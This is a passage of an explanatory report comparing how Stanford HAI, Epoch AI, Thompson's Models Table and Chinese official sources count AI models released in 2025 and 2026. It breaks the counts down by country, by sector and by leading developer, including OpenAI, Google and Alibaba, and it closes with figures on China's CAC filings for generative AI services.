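| China | 30 (32%) | 81 (34%) |
| Elsewhere or not shown | 15 (16%) | 34 (14%) |

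In the right-hand column, Google DeepMind counts as American. Thompson lists 27 Google DeepMind models for 2025. Counting them as British would cut the American total to 95, or 40% of the list, and would change the American share more than switching from one tracker to the other.

### Companies and universities

Companies developed 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on their own, according to Stanford HAI. Another five came from companies and universities working together, two from other kinds of organisation, and one from academia alone. Universities released more notable models than companies until 2014.

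The rule for sectors is stricter than the rule for countries. Epoch AI calls a model a collaboration between industry and academia only if at least 30% of the authors come from each. If a paper has nine authors at an American company and one at a Chinese university, Stanford HAI credits the model to China as well as the United States, but Epoch AI classes it as industry alone.

Universities contribute to more notable models than are counted as coming from academia alone. In Stanford HAI's figures by organisation, Tsinghua University has four notable models for 2025 and the University of Illinois has three. Only one model that year came from academia alone, so most of these must have involved partners outside academia.

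Universities also developed few of the models in Thompson's broad list. Thompson names a university as sole or joint developer for nine of the 237 entries for 2025, including Stanford's s1-32B and ETH Zürich's Apertus. Stanford HAI's figure for academia may rise as papers gain citations, but a delay in citations can't explain the low number in Thompson's list, which doesn't require citations.

### The leading developers

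OpenAI had the largest number of notable models in 2025, while Google had the most entries in Thompson's Models Table. The figures in the right-hand column come from a recount of that list.

| Developer | Notable models, 2025 | *Models Table* entries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 12 |
| Google | 12 | 28 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 5 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 10 |
| LG | 4 | 3 |
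| Nvidia | 2 | 14 |
| Baidu | 1 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 0 or 1 | 10 |

Google leads Thompson's list partly because it releases many small and specialised models. Ten of Google's 28 entries are Gemma models, which people can download and run themselves. They include DolphinGemma, for studying dolphin sounds, and a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. Another five are Gemini Robotics models. Few of these would meet Epoch AI's tests for cost or number of users, although some could qualify by setting a record on a benchmark.

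Nvidia's position changes even more. Eight of its 14 entries belong to its Nemotron line, and at least two of those are reworked versions of Meta's Llama models. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and it publishes many models for other developers to build on. Such models can be useful even if none of them has a million monthly users.

OpenAI benefits from the same usage criterion. A model it adds to ChatGPT can reach a million users almost at once, so even a minor version is likely to qualify.

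But this doesn't explain why OpenAI has more notable models than entries in Thompson's list, which has no test of notability. At least seven of its 19 notable models must be missing from the list's 2025 entries. Some of the missing models may be image or video generators, since Epoch AI accepts models from any field. For example, OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 that year, and Thompson doesn't list it. An agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user, could also qualify if it had its own trained model. Stanford HAI doesn't name the 19 models, so the number of each kind is uncertain.

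Thompson's list also omits some language models. It includes five Anthropic models for 2025 but leaves out Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding them would bring the total to seven, the same as Anthropic's count of notable models.

Notable models are more concentrated among a few developers than the models in Thompson's list. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together have 42 credits among the 95 notable models, or about 44%. The top three developers in Thompson's list, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia, have 24% of the entries.

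The ranking for earlier years is less certain. For 2024, the text of the 2025 Stanford HAI report lists six notable models from Google and four from Alibaba, while its chart shows seven and six. Both list seven from OpenAI. Google has the most notable models since 2014, with 191, followed by Meta with 86 and OpenAI with 59. But Google's total rose by only four between the last two editions of the report, even though the newer one added 12 Google models from 2025, so Epoch AI must have removed or reclassified at least eight of Google's older models.

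### Countries the trackers may miss

A country can have few models in a tracker either because the compilers never found its models, which is a gap in coverage, or because they found them and judged that they didn't qualify.

Stanford HAI warns of such gaps in Epoch AI's data and in Ecosystem Graphs, and asks readers to report missing models. Epoch AI has made a particular effort to find Chinese models, but thinks its coverage of them may still be worse because its staff find Chinese-language documents and websites harder to search. It expects this to matter less for the models trained with the most compute, which attract more attention. For the large-scale list, Rahman and colleagues also ran an automated search for non-English announcements.

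Epoch AI notes that Chinese models have historically been less likely to qualify as notable, so it used its full database for the study of compute in China. After removing incomplete records, it had 2,233 models in January 2025, of which 485 (22%) had at least one developer headquartered in China. In the large-scale list, China's share is about a quarter and rising, while the United States has more than half.

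The second explanation probably explains much of the difference for France, which has one notable model for 2025 but ten entries in Thompson's list, eight of them from Mistral. Epoch AI is unlikely to have missed a developer as prominent as Mistral, which had three notable models in the first count for 2024. Most of Mistral's 2025 models probably didn't pass the tests, or hadn't yet passed them when Stanford HAI took its snapshot.

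### China's official counts

Chinese sources give much higher totals. Xinhua's *China tops global AI model count, over 1,500 large models released* (2025) reported 1,509 Chinese large models out of 3,755 worldwide. Yicai Global (2025) attributed the Chinese figure to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

Both totals cover every model released up to July 2025, so they can't be compared with annual figures. Xinhua calls the models large AI models, which could include image and video generators, while Yicai Global calls them large language models. China's 40% share of the total is somewhat higher than its share of either Stanford HAI's or Thompson's count for 2025.

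China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), publishes a different kind of count, based on filings and registrations. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people must file it with the authorities. Local offices separately register apps and features that simply call a model already on file. In its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC reported 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps and features by the end of October 2026.

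The filings are closer to a count of models, but they still count services. They can include services that generate images or video, and they may omit models that developers never offer to the Chinese public. The filing date can also differ from the model's release date. Adding the 955 registrations would count many models more than once, because those apps run on models already on file.

The news outlet Yicai gave the end-of-June totals in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The figures for July and August are the end-of-October totals minus both the end-of-June totals and the additions for September and October.

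| 2026 | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |

New filings rose by 11% between the first and last of these periods, while registrations more than tripled. The sum of the two columns nearly doubled, from 188 to 357, mostly because more apps were using models already on file with the regulator.
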